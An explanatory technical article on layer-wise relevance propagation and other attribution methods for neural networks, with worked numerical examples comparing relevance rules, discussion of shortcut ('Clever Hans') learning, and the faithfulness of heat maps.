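# Layer-wise relevance propagation and other attribution methods for finding out how a neural network decides

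## What does a heat map say about how a network decides?

An attribution method gives each feature of an input, such as each pixel of an image, a score for its part in one output of a machine-learning model. A heat map displays the scores for one image as another image. Researchers use heat maps to find out how neural networks reach their decisions, because a network consists of up to billions of numbers and comes with no explanation of its decisions. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is one of many attribution methods. Sebastian Bach and colleagues published it in 2015, and they call the score of a pixel or a neuron its relevance. Two methods can produce different maps of the same decision, sometimes because one map is wrong about the network and sometimes because the methods measure different things.

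### Layers, neurons and scores

A classifier takes an input and assigns it to one of several classes. In a neural network that classifies photographs, the pixel values enter at the first layer and the computation runs through a series of layers, each made up of simple units that the field calls neurons. A neuron multiplies each activation aᵢ from the layer before it by a weight wᵢⱼ, adds up the products and a constant bⱼ, and applies a nonlinear function ρ to the sum:

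aⱼ = ρ(Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ)

The result is the neuron's activation. A common choice for ρ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The last layer has one neuron for each class, and its value is that class's output score. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the correct class tends to get the highest score.

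Most classifiers then convert the output scores into probabilities that add up to one, so the probability of each class depends on the scores of all the classes. With two classes at scores of 4 and 1, the usual formula gives the first class a probability of about 95%. If the second score drops to 0, the first class's probability rises to about 98%, although its own score is unchanged. A pixel can therefore raise the probability of "horse" just by lowering the score for "cow", and a map of the probability may differ from a map of the output score. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines the task of an attribution method as determining how much each input feature contributes to one chosen output, usually that of the correct class. Heat maps usually show features that raise the output in red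 and those that lower it in blue.

### What test accuracy leaves out

Developers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, a collection of examples kept out of training. Suppose a fruit packer wants to detect bruised apples. The staff photograph the unbruised apples in the morning and the bruised ones in the evening, when a lamp throws a shadow into the lower left corner of each picture. A developer shuffles the photographs, trains a network on most of them and tests it on the rest. A network that detects bruises will do well on the test, but so will one that detects the shadow, because the test photographs come from the same mornings and evenings as the training photographs.

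The two networks have different strategies. A model's strategy is the features it relies on for a group of inputs and how it uses them. Detecting the shadow is a shortcut, a strategy that works on the available data through an accidental correlation and fails when the correlation breaks, in this case when someone moves the lamp. The shadow is the confounder, the feature that the shortcut relies on.

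Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a real case in a public image collection. Two classifiers both recognised horses with high test accuracy, but one relied on a copyright tag in the photographs. The researchers also consider more testing as a remedy. In theory, one could infer a model's strategy from its behaviour on enough independent data, but images can vary in far too many ways to try them all, and test sets are often small and unrepresentative. Photographs from a second packing plant might well expose the problem with the shadow if that plant lights its apples differently, but a fall in accuracy would not tell the developer what had gone wrong.

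The researchers who developed LRP call a shortcut a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse in Berlin that seemed, around 1904, to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported in *Clever Hans* that the horse answered correctly in 89% of 56 tests when it could see the questioner, and in 6% of 35 tests when large blinders blocked its view. Questioners unknowingly jerked their heads slightly upward when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw this movement.

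### How the score would change, and what it consists of

A heat map can show either how sensitive a score is to each input or how much each input contributes to it. For example, suppose the score is f = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ and the input is (1, 2), so that f = 4. Sensitivity is the rate at which the score changes as an input changes, which is 3 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. Decomposition divides the score of 4 among the inputs, attributing 3 × 1 = 3 to x₁ and 0.5 × 2 = 1 to x₂. These contributions add up to the score, but sensitivities need not.

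The difference grows when the input changes and the model stays the same:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Score | Sensitivities | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 4 | 3 and 0.5 | 3 and 1 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 3 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 |
| (0.5, 6) | 4.5 | 3 and 0.5 | 1.5 and 3 |

At (0, 2), the model is highly sensitive to x₁, although x₁ contributes nothing. At (0.5, 6), ranking the inputs by sensitivity gives the opposite order from ranking them by contribution.

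Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, use a linear classifier of this kind to argue for decomposition. They take xₚ to measure how strongly a feature is present at pixel p, and argue that the feature should count as relevant when it is present and the classifier reacts to it. The product xₚwₚ depends on both conditions. Sensitivity analysis gives wₚ² or |wₚ|, which doesn't depend on the image or show whether the feature counts for or against the class. In their example from a real network, a photograph of a scooter, the sensitivity map has high values on the empty street, while the LRP map highlights parts of the scooter. They say the street has high values because motorbike-like structures there would raise the score.

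Samek and his co-authors include inventors of LRP, and their example does not show that sensitivity is a mistake, since someone who wants to know which small changes would alter a decision needs the sensitivities. Their explanation of the street is also slightly loose, because a derivative describes very small changes and a motorbike is a large one. The more serious problem arises when a reader mistakes a sensitivity map for an explanation of the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example of a function of one input that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the sensitivity is zero, although the input is responsible for the whole score.

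One difficulty with decomposition is that a contribution depends on the zero point from which it is measured. In the example above, x₁ contributes 3 because the score would fall by 3 if x₁ were 0. Measured from x₁ = 1, the same input would contribute nothing. The reference input that stands for "feature absent" is called the baseline, and for images it is often black, with all pixels at zero. Ancona and colleagues call an attribution local if it describes the effect of tiny changes around the input, and global if it describes the effect of a feature compared with the baseline. They illustrate this with two investments that together make up a person's capital in ten years. The return on each unit of money is a local attribution. The amount of final capital an investment produces, which also depends on the sum invested, is a global attribution. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*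 (2019) concludes that local and global attributions capture different things and that researchers should compare them separately.

### One explanation for each input

In a linear model the weights are the same for every input, so one list of weights describes the model completely. A nonlinear model has no such list. For example, a network can compute f = max(x₁, x₂) with a single ReLU as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The sensitivities of f to x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0 at the input (3, 1), and 0 and 1 at (1, 3). Averaging over both inputs gives one half for each feature, which is wrong at both inputs.

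Lapuschkin and colleagues show the same effect on real data. A linear model that separates species of iris uses sepal width for every flower, whereas a nonlinear model uses different combinations of width and length for different flowers. For a deep network that recognises ships, the decisive part is the wheelhouse in one photograph and the sails or the bow in another. The average of the individual ship heat maps is brightest at the centre of the image, which reflects how people photograph ships more than how the network recognises them.

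The max function also shows why there can be many attribution methods. At (3, 1) the score is 3. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the score only to 1, because x₂ is then the larger input, and setting x₂ to 0 changes nothing. Together, the two removals account for 2 of the 3 units. A decomposition must still assign the remaining unit to the inputs, and the model's formula does not determine how. Conservation doesn't either, because it only requires the relevance in every layer to add up to the output score. Samek and colleagues accept that a good decomposition needs further criteria, such as how a pixel's relevance relates to its effect on the score.

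### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model computes, and plausible to the extent that it agrees with what a person expects to see. In the apple example, a heat map that is bright on the bruise convinces the packer, but it is unfaithful to the network that detects the shadow. A map that is bright in the empty lower left corner is faithful to that network, but the packer takes it for a software fault. The first map would be faithful if it belonged to the network that detects bruises. Because faithfulness depends on the model as well as the map, nobody can judge it from the map alone.

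In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement at all. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Human approval instead measures plausibility, which *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) points out depends on the user's knowledge and biases and is a proper subject for user studies.

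Jacovi and Goldberg extend the warning to studies that measure whether explanations help people with a task. They imagine a system that marks random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and would make better decisions, although none of the maps would reflect the model's reasoning. They suggest that the worst case may be a plausible but unfaithful explanation, for instance when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A shortcut is by definition a strategy that people did not intend the model to use, so a faithful map of it will often look wrong. A developer who audits a model with whichever attribution method gives the most sensible maps may therefore discard the methods that would have revealed the shortcut.

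It is harder to say how to establish faithfulness without human judgement. Researchers can inspect every weight and activation of a network, but they have no accepted way to translate these into a decision process that they could compare with a heat map. They therefore use proxies, each with its own assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Jacovi and Goldberg add that perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, because an explanation is simpler than the model and so loses information, and a determined critic will always find inputs on which the two differ. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given task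 or region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose.

### From a map to a test

Suppose the packer's developer takes the bright corner seriously. The map gives a location, but it doesn't show whether the network responds to the darkness of the shadow or to its edge, or whether the corner matters in other photographs. The developer has a hypothesis about the network's strategy and can test it with an intervention, a change made to the input or the model to see whether a feature affects the output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) defends a demanding version of this idea. It argues that an explanation consists of claims about what would happen if someone altered the thing it describes, and that a check is useful only if it could refute those claims.

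Pfungst first noticed the questioners' small movements and then made them on purpose. When he lowered his head without bending his body, Hans began to tap in 29 of 30 tests. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and did not move until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14 times.

With images, the details of the intervention matter. The developer could paint a grey patch over the corner of the apple photograph, but the patch removes the shadow and also adds a shape that was not in the training data, and either could change the score. Photographing the same apple with the lamp on and then off is cleaner. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, recommend interventions of this kind, which change the scene rather than edit the picture. They studied programs that learn to play video games, a field where heat maps had become common evidence. In 11 papers they found 46 claims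 that rested on heat maps, and the papers gave further or more direct experimental evidence for only 3 of those claims.

In the game Breakout, the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. Heat maps were bright on the gap, or tunnel, that a program had opened in the wall, and a popular inference was that the program had learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by mirroring the wall, which moved the tunnel. If the claim were true in general, the bright region should have moved with the tunnel, but the pattern did not hold. Lapuschkin and colleagues, who applied LRP to other Breakout programs, had taken the shift of relevance during training as a sign of an emerging tunnel strategy. The mirror test does not refute them, since the programs and the attribution methods differed. It also measured changes in the heat maps rather than in the paddle's movements, so the maps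 could be at fault rather than the inference about the program.

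## How does layer-wise relevance propagation compute a heat map?

LRP computes a heat map by running a trained network forwards once and then passing the output score back through the layers until it is distributed over the pixels. The amount assigned to each neuron or pixel is called its relevance. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defines the method by a set of constraints. A neuron must pass all of its relevance to the neurons that feed into it, and its own relevance is the sum of the amounts it receives from the layer above. Many formulas satisfy these constraints, so two people who apply LRP to the same photograph and the same network can get different maps if they choose different formulas.

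### One pass forwards and one pass back

In the forward pass, the network classifies the image as usual and the program stores every activation. Neuron i contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to the sum zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ inside neuron j of the next layer. The user then picks a class, usually the one the network predicted, and sets the relevance of that class's output neuron to its output score. The other output neurons get a relevance of zero.

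The backward pass starts from there. The simplest way to redistribute relevance is the basic rule, which also goes by the names z-rule and LRP-0. It splits the relevance of neuron j in proportion to the contributions to its sum:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases is small enough to work through by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂)

f = h₁ + h₂

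At the input (1, 2), h₁ is 3, h₂ is 1 and the score f is 4. The score consists of 3 from h₁ and 1 from h₂, so these are their relevances. The sum in h₁ consists of 1 from x₁ and 2 from x₂, and its relevance of 3 splits in the same way. In h₂ the contributions are 2 and −1, which add up to its relevance of 1, so x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets −1. The total relevance is 1 + 2 = 3 for x₁ and 2 − 1 = 1 for x₂. The relevance adds up to 4 in every layer, which is the conservation property.

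The same formula applies to convolutional layers, because they also compute weighted sums. A max-pooling neuron outputs only its largest input, so all its relevance goes to that input. A ReLU neuron with a negative sum contributes nothing to the next layer, so it gets no relevance. Once a neuron's relevance is known, LRP splits it among the inputs without using the nonlinear function ρ. Bach and colleagues point out that LRP therefore doesn't require the network to have derivatives.

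Conservation alone would allow some strange maps. For example, splitting the relevance of h₂ by the absolute sizes of its inputs' contributions, 2 and 1, gives ⅔ to x₁ and ⅓ to x₂. The total is right, but x₂ gets positive relevance even though it partly suppresses h₂. Bach and colleagues use a similar example to argue for signed contributions, so that positive relevance means evidence for the class and negative relevance means evidence against it.

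### Rules for hidden layers

The basic rule causes trouble when positive and negative contributions almost cancel. Contributions of 100 and −99 add up to 1, and the rule turns one unit of relevance into 100 units and −99 units. The epsilon rule makes the denominator larger by a constant ε:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

The constant ε absorbs some of the relevance. With ε = 1 at both steps of the example, h₁ and h₂ get 2.4 and 0.8, and the inputs get 1.4 and 0.8, so 1.8 of the 4 units are lost. With ε = 10, only 0.22 units reach the inputs, and a very large ε absorbs almost everything. Some neurons lose a larger share than others. At ε = 1, h₁ passes on three quarters of its relevance, but h₂ passes on only half because its contributions partly cancel. The rule thus dampens the relevance passed on by weak or contradictory neurons, but it no longer conserves the total.

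The gamma rule favours positive contributions without losing relevance. It replaces each weight wᵢⱼ by wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺, where wᵢⱼ⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ aₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

Setting γ = 1 doubles the positive weights. The contributions to h₂ become 4 and −1, so its relevance splits into 4/3 and −1/3. Both weights into h₁ are positive, so its split stays the same. The inputs receive total relevances of 7/3 and 5/3.

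The alpha-beta rule treats positive contributions zᵢⱼ⁺ and negative contributions zᵢⱼ⁻ separately. In the notation of Samek and colleagues, it is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α·zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β·zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻) Rⱼ, with α − β = 1.

In the 2015 paper, the condition is α + β = 1, which only reverses the sign of β. A user can choose how much weight to give counter-evidence. With α = 1 and β = 0 it gets none, so x₁ receives all the relevance of h₂ and each input ends up with 2. This case is called the z⁺-rule and is the limit of the gamma rule as γ grows. With α = 2 and β = 1, negative relevance can appear in the map.

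Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) point out in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* that the alpha-beta rule conserves relevance only at neurons with both positive and negative contributions, a condition the literature usually leaves implicit. In the example, h₁ has no negative contributions, so with α = 2 the rule sends back twice the relevance that h₁ has. The same doubling occurs at the output, and the inputs end up with 8 and 6, a total of 14 for a score of 4. Gibaru and Nyiri fix the rule by splitting all of a neuron's relevance among its contributions when they all have the same sign.

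| Rule | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 7/3 | 5/3 | 4 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| α = 2, β = 1, unrepaired | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| α = 2, β = 1, repaired | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The basic rule gives x₁ much more relevance than x₂, whereas α = 1, β = 0 gives them equal relevance. At the input (1, 3), where the score is 4.5, the two rules rank the inputs in opposite orders. The basic rule gives 3 to x₁ and 1.5 to x₂, while α = 1, β = 0 gives 1.5 to x₁ and 3 to x₂. Both maps conserve the score. They differ because x₂ raises h₁ and lowers h₂, and only the basic rule counts the second effect against x₂.

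### A rule for pixels

All these rules multiply a weight by an activation, so an input of zero gets no relevance. For hidden neurons this makes sense, because an activation of zero usually means that the neuron has detected nothing. A pixel of zero may simply be black, and black can be evidence. Developers also often shift pixel values so that some are negative. For the first layer, Montavon and colleagues therefore proposed a rule in 2017 that uses the lowest value l and the highest value u that a pixel can take:

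Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ − lwᵢⱼ⁺ − uwᵢⱼ⁻) / Σₖ (xₖwₖⱼ − lwₖⱼ⁺ − uwₖⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ⁻ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. The rule measures how far the pixel lies above its minimum if the weight is positive, and how far it lies below its maximum if the weight is negative. Suppose both inputs of the example can range from 0 to 4. In h₂, x₁ then counts for 2 and x₂ for −1 + 2 = 1, because x₂ could have been as high as 4, which would have switched h₂ off. The inputs receive relevance scores of 5/3 and 7/3, so x₂ now ranks first at (1, 2) as well.

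The pixel rule makes the choice of a reference value explicit, but the other rules also use one. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) classes LRP as attribution with an implicit baseline, meaning that the method, rather than the user, sets the reference. Under the basic rule, the reference for a pixel is zero, which can mean black, white or medium grey depending on how the developer has scaled the images.

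### The experiments of 2015

In experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Bach and colleagues coded black as 1 and white as −1 so that empty paper could carry relevance. The basic rule then gave high relevance to the blank space at the top of an open 4, where a stroke would have made it a 9. In early deletion tests, the prediction for the correct digit fell quickly when they inverted the most relevant pixels first, and slowly when they inverted pixels with relevance near zero. Inverting the pixels that counted against an 8 turned some 3s into 8s. Bach and colleagues remark that digits favour their method slightly, because people and networks are likely to use similar features to recognise them.

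They also tried LRP on an older kind of image classifier, which counts small visual patterns and feeds the counts to a kernel method. For a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2009, a collection of everyday photographs, blue sky seemed to count as evidence for aeroplanes, and wood and plaster with a fur-like texture got positive relevance for cats. They inferred this from heat maps and did not test it by changing the sky or the wood.

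### The basic rule and gradient times input

Gradient times input, a simpler attribution method, multiplies each input by the derivative of the score with respect to that input. In the example, the derivatives at (1, 2) are 1 + 2 = 3 for x₁ and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for x₂. Multiplying them by the inputs gives 3 and 1, the same values as the basic rule.

This holds for every ReLU network without biases. Suppose the relevance of each neuron in some layer is its activation times the derivative of the score with respect to that activation, Rⱼ = aⱼgⱼ. This is true at the output, where the derivative is 1. If neuron j is active, then aⱼ = zⱼ, so aⱼ cancels the denominator of the basic rule and neuron i receives aᵢwᵢⱼgⱼ from neuron j. If neuron j is inactive, it passes on neither relevance nor a derivative. Summing over the active neurons j gives Rᵢ = aᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ. By the chain rule, Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ is the derivative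 of the score with respect to aᵢ. The same argument applies to each lower layer, down to the pixels.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list this equivalence for the epsilon rule, where it becomes exact as ε approaches zero. Their claim that gradient times input adds up to the score only if the model is linear is too strict, since the example network is not linear and 3 + 1 = 4. The sum equals the score in any ReLU network without biases, because doubling all the inputs doubles the score.

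The equivalence weakens Samek and colleagues' case for using LRP instead of sensitivity analysis. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value in standard software gives the same result as LRP's basic rule, so only the other rules distinguish LRP.

### Biases and batch normalisation

A bias is part of the sum zⱼ but does not come from any neuron in the layer below. If h₁ had a bias of 1, its activation would be 4 and the score would be 5. Under the basic rule, x₁ and x₂ would still get 1 and 2 from h₁, and the remaining 1 of relevance would stay with the bias. Bach and colleagues note that it can be left there or divided among the inputs. Dropping the bias from the denominator divides that relevance in proportion to the inputs' contributions. If the bias stays in the denominator, the basic rule still equals gradient times input, but the pixels' relevances no longer add up to the score.

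In a deep network, biases can take most of the score, and that share is missing from the heat map. Gibaru and Nyiri treated each bias as an extra input and ran several rules on VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights, for 200 photographs. On average, the biases held 92% of the score under the basic rule and 16% with α = 1 and β = 0. About half the relevance in the basic map was negative, and the positive and negative values alternated from pixel to pixel and largely cancelled. The heat map alone doesn't show how little the pixels add up to.

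Many image classifiers apply batch normalisation between layers. This operation subtracts a stored mean μ from a neuron's sum, divides by a stored standard deviation σ, multiplies by a constant s and adds a constant t. In a trained network all four numbers are fixed, so the operation is linear, and one can merge it into the layer before it without changing the function the network computes. Each weight w becomes sw/σ, and the bias b becomes s(b − μ)/σ + t.

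Merging the layers may change the heat map, however. Suppose a neuron's inputs contribute 5 in total and the normalisation simply subtracts 4, leaving 1. After merging, the neuron has a bias of −4, and the basic rule splits one unit of relevance into 5 units for the inputs and −4 for the bias. If a program instead passes the relevance through the normalisation unchanged and then splits it among the inputs, they get 1 unit in total. Practitioners usually merge the layers first, so that each rule applies to an ordinary weighted sum.

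### Deep Taylor decomposition

So far the rules have only an intuitive justification. A Taylor expansion offers a more principled way to divide up a score, because it approximates a function by its value and slopes at a nearby reference point. If the function is zero at that point, called a root point, the approximation is a sum of one term per input. Each term is the slope for that input times the difference between the input and its reference value, and can serve as the input's relevance. Bach and colleagues considered doing this for the whole network but found root points hard to choose. The nearest root may look just like the original image to a person, and a straight line between photographs of two different classes passes through pictures that resemble no real image.

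Deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues published in 2017, expands one neuron at a time instead. As Samek and colleagues summarise it, the method assumes that the relevance of a ReLU neuron is its activation times a positive constant. To find a root point, it lowers all positively contributing inputs together until the activation just reaches zero, leaving the other inputs unchanged. For h₂ at (1, 2), this means lowering x₁ from 1 to 0.5. The slope for x₁ is 2 and the distance is 0.5, so x₁ gets a relevance of 1, while x₂ gets none because its distance is zero. This is the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, and the derivation gives the same formula for any number of inputs. A similar derivation gives the pixel rule when the search for a root point is restricted to permitted pixel values.

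The difficulty is that h₂ has many root points, and each justifies a different split:

| Root point for h₂ | How to reach it from (1, 2) | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2) | lower x₁ only | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | lower both to zero | 2 | −1 |
| (0.53, 2.12) | take the shortest path | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| (1, 4) | raise x₂ only | 0 | 1 |

The second row is the basic rule. In the last row, x₂ gets all the credit because it is low enough to leave h₂ on. The Taylor expansion is exact in all four cases, so it gives no reason to prefer any of them. Leon Sixt and Tim Landgraf reached a more general version of this conclusion in *A Rigorous Study of the Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022). The method reduces to gradient times input if the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, but the theory can justify any explanation if they may move with the input. They also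 found that the root points often lie in regions where the network follows a different linear formula than at the input, which undermines the expansion.

Two further assumptions can fail. A neuron with a positive bias may stay active even when all the inputs that raise its activation are zero, and then the search finds no root. The "constant" in a neuron's relevance also isn't quite constant one layer further down. Samek and colleagues argue that it depends only weakly on any single activation, because two nested sums dilute the effect. In a network as small as the example, the effect isn't diluted enough. If x₁ and x₂ were hidden neurons, the factor for x₁ would be 2 at the input (1, 2) and 2.5 at (2, 2). Deep Taylor decomposition shows that a rule is consistent with a certain choice of reference, but it doesn't justify that choice.

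### Different rules for different layers

Early applications of LRP often used one rule for the whole network. In 2016, Samek and colleagues favoured α = 2, β = 1, partly because it gave "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps", but added that no single rule suits all models. Practitioners now usually combine several rules into a "composite".

Montavon and colleagues explained in a 2019 overview why different layers use different rules. The layers closest to the output have relatively few neurons for many classes, so one neuron often serves several classes. The basic rule suits these layers because it stays close to the function that the network computes. In the middle layers, the same weights apply at many positions and small variations accumulate, which the epsilon rule filters out. Near the pixels, the gamma rule spreads relevance more evenly over whole features, and the pixel rule handles the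 input. Sarpong and Commey instead describe the gamma rule as one for upper layers. Because the choice of rules varies this much, readers cannot reproduce a heat map from a paper that reports only that LRP was used.

There is some evidence that the basic rule alone works poorly on deep networks. Gibaru and Nyiri blurred patches of photographs in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the area between the two curves of VGG-16's response. A larger area means that the map better separates important patches from unimportant ones. The area was 0.053 for the basic rule, −0.001 for a random map, and 0.431 both for α = 1, β = 0 and for the repaired rule with α = 2, β = 1. A weakness of the last two rules is that their maps hardly change when computed for a different class. The experiment used one rule throughout each network, so it doesn't show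 which composite is best.

Maximilian Kohlbrenner and colleagues addressed that question in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2020). They measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside a box that a person had drawn around the object, and composites placed more of it there than single rules did. But Bach and colleagues had pointed out five years earlier that pixels outside an object can be real evidence, like the blank space above the 4. The share of relevance inside the box therefore measures faithfulness only if one already knows that the network uses what is in the box. If the network relies on a watermark in the corner instead, a rule that keeps relevance inside the box is the wrong one for an audit.

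### Axioms that LRP meets and fails

We can also judge the rules by which general requirements, or axioms, they satisfy. Sarpong and Commey characterise LRP by layer-wise conservation and note that this implies completeness, the requirement that the attributions add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at a baseline. LRP's attributions add up to the score itself, so the two sums agree only if the baseline score is zero, as it is for a black image in a network without biases. Their statement also applies only to rules that conserve relevance, which excludes the epsilon rule and any rule that leaves some relevance with the biases.

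Two other axioms on their list are harder to satisfy. Implementation invariance requires networks that compute the same function to get the same attributions. The other axiom requires that an input the function doesn't depend on gets zero. The rule with α = 1, β = 0 can violate both. Suppose one layer computes u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₂, and the output is ReLU(u − v). The x₂ terms cancel, so the output equals ReLU(x₁). At (1, 2) the output is 1. Because v contributes negatively, the rule assigns all the relevance to u, then divides it between x₁ and x₂ in the ratio 1 to 2. So x₂ gets ⅔ of the relevance even though it has no influence on the output. In a network that computes ReLU(x₁) directly, x₂ would get nothing.

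The basic rule gives the correct answer of (1, 0) for both networks, as expected, because it is equivalent to gradient times input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* criticised LRP in 2017 for breaking implementation invariance, and the criticism holds for many LRP rules. A defender of LRP could reply that the two networks process x₂ differently inside, and that an explanation of the computation may reflect this. But the rules that break implementation invariance would still mislead a developer who wants to know whether the output depends on x₂.

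The basic rule fails a different requirement on the list, continuity, under which a tiny change in the input should not make the attributions jump. In the network with h₁ and h₂, as x₂ rises towards 4 while x₁ stays at 1, the score approaches 5 and the basic relevances approach 3 and 2. Just beyond 4, h₂ is off and the relevances are 1 and 4, although the score has hardly moved. Under α = 1, β = 0, the relevances approach 1 and 4 as x₂ approaches 4 from either side. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that the basic rule jumps in this way when a ReLU neuron switches on or off, whereas α = 1, β = 0 is continuous there. Any of the rules may jump when a different input becomes the largest at a max-pooling neuron. Gibaru and Nyiri also added barely visible noise to 40 photographs and measured how much the heat maps of VGG-16 changed. The median change was 1.5% under the basic rule and 0.06% to 0.11% under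 three other rules.

### Relevance as a flow

Gibaru and Nyiri's main contribution is a common mathematical description of these rules. They treat relevance as a fluid that flows from the output through the network's connections to the inputs and biases. Conservation requires that as much flows out of each hidden neuron as flows in. A rule also needs a reference, which gives the proportions in which the flow should divide at each neuron. The reference is the signed contributions for the basic rule, and only the positive contributions for the rule with α = 1, β = 0.

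Their theorem uses relative entropy, a measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. Among all flows that conserve relevance, only the one that the corresponding LRP rule computes has a relative entropy of zero to the reference, provided the reference amounts at each neuron don't add up to zero. The result connects LRP to optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move quantities from one distribution to another. It justifies the rule less than the word "optimal" might suggest. Because the minimum is always zero, conserving relevance never requires moving away from the reference, and the rule is only as good as the reference that someone chose. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that the theorem neither selects a reference nor guarantees faithfulness.

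The formulation is more useful for finding faults in existing rules and building new ones. It led to a repair of the alpha-beta rule, which matters in newer networks such as ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image classifier whose hidden neurons can have negative values. In that network, the original rule with α = 1 and β = 0 lost a median of 45% of the score, at points where all contributions were negative, while the repaired rule lost none.

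They also propose a new rule, Sinkhorn relevance propagation, which compares the amounts on all connections with the reference at once instead of comparing proportions neuron by neuron. On VGG-16 it did worse than α = 1, β = 0 in the patch test, scoring 0.329 against 0.431, and took 22 seconds per image instead of 0.16. Its results also depend on how a network scales its activations. In a small example with a score of 5, they multiplied one hidden neuron's activation by nine and divided its outgoing weight by nine, which leaves the function unchanged. The relevance that the new rule sent through this neuron rose from 3.3 to 4.3, while under α = 1, β = 0 it stayed at 4.

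## How do other attribution methods compute theirs, and why do the results differ?

Attribution methods fall roughly into three groups. Gradient methods use derivatives of the output score. Propagation methods, including LRP, pass a quantity back through the layers by special rules, and perturbation methods alter the input and record how the score changes. The groups differ in how much computation and access to the network they need, but many of the differences in their results arise because the methods measure different quantities. The small network from the previous section can illustrate this with results that are easy to check by hand. It computes f = h₁ + h₂, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂), and its score at the input (1, 2) is 4.

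### Gradient methods

The simplest heat map shows the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel. Karen Simonyan and colleagues applied this to deep image classifiers in 2013, and the result is usually called a saliency map. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass. In the example, the gradient is (3, 0.5).

A gradient can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off, as with the flat function in the first section. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its derivative at x = 1 is only 0.034. Gradients can also change abruptly from one input to the next, which makes saliency maps look grainy.

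SmoothGrad reduces the grain by adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the gradients. The main choice is the amount of noise. If the noise in the example has a standard deviation of 0.5 for each input, h₂ is off in about 17% of the noisy copies, and the average gradient is (2.67, 0.58). Sarpong and Commey point out that this average is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the function, so SmoothGrad describes a smoother function than the one the network computes. The amount of computation grows with the number of copies, and 50 copies is a common recommendation.

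Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to deal with effects that level off. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each feature has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

For f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), this gives the full 0.993. In the example network with a baseline of (0, 0), both hidden neurons are active along the whole line, so the gradient stays at (3, 0.5) and the attributions are (3, 1), the same as for gradient times input.

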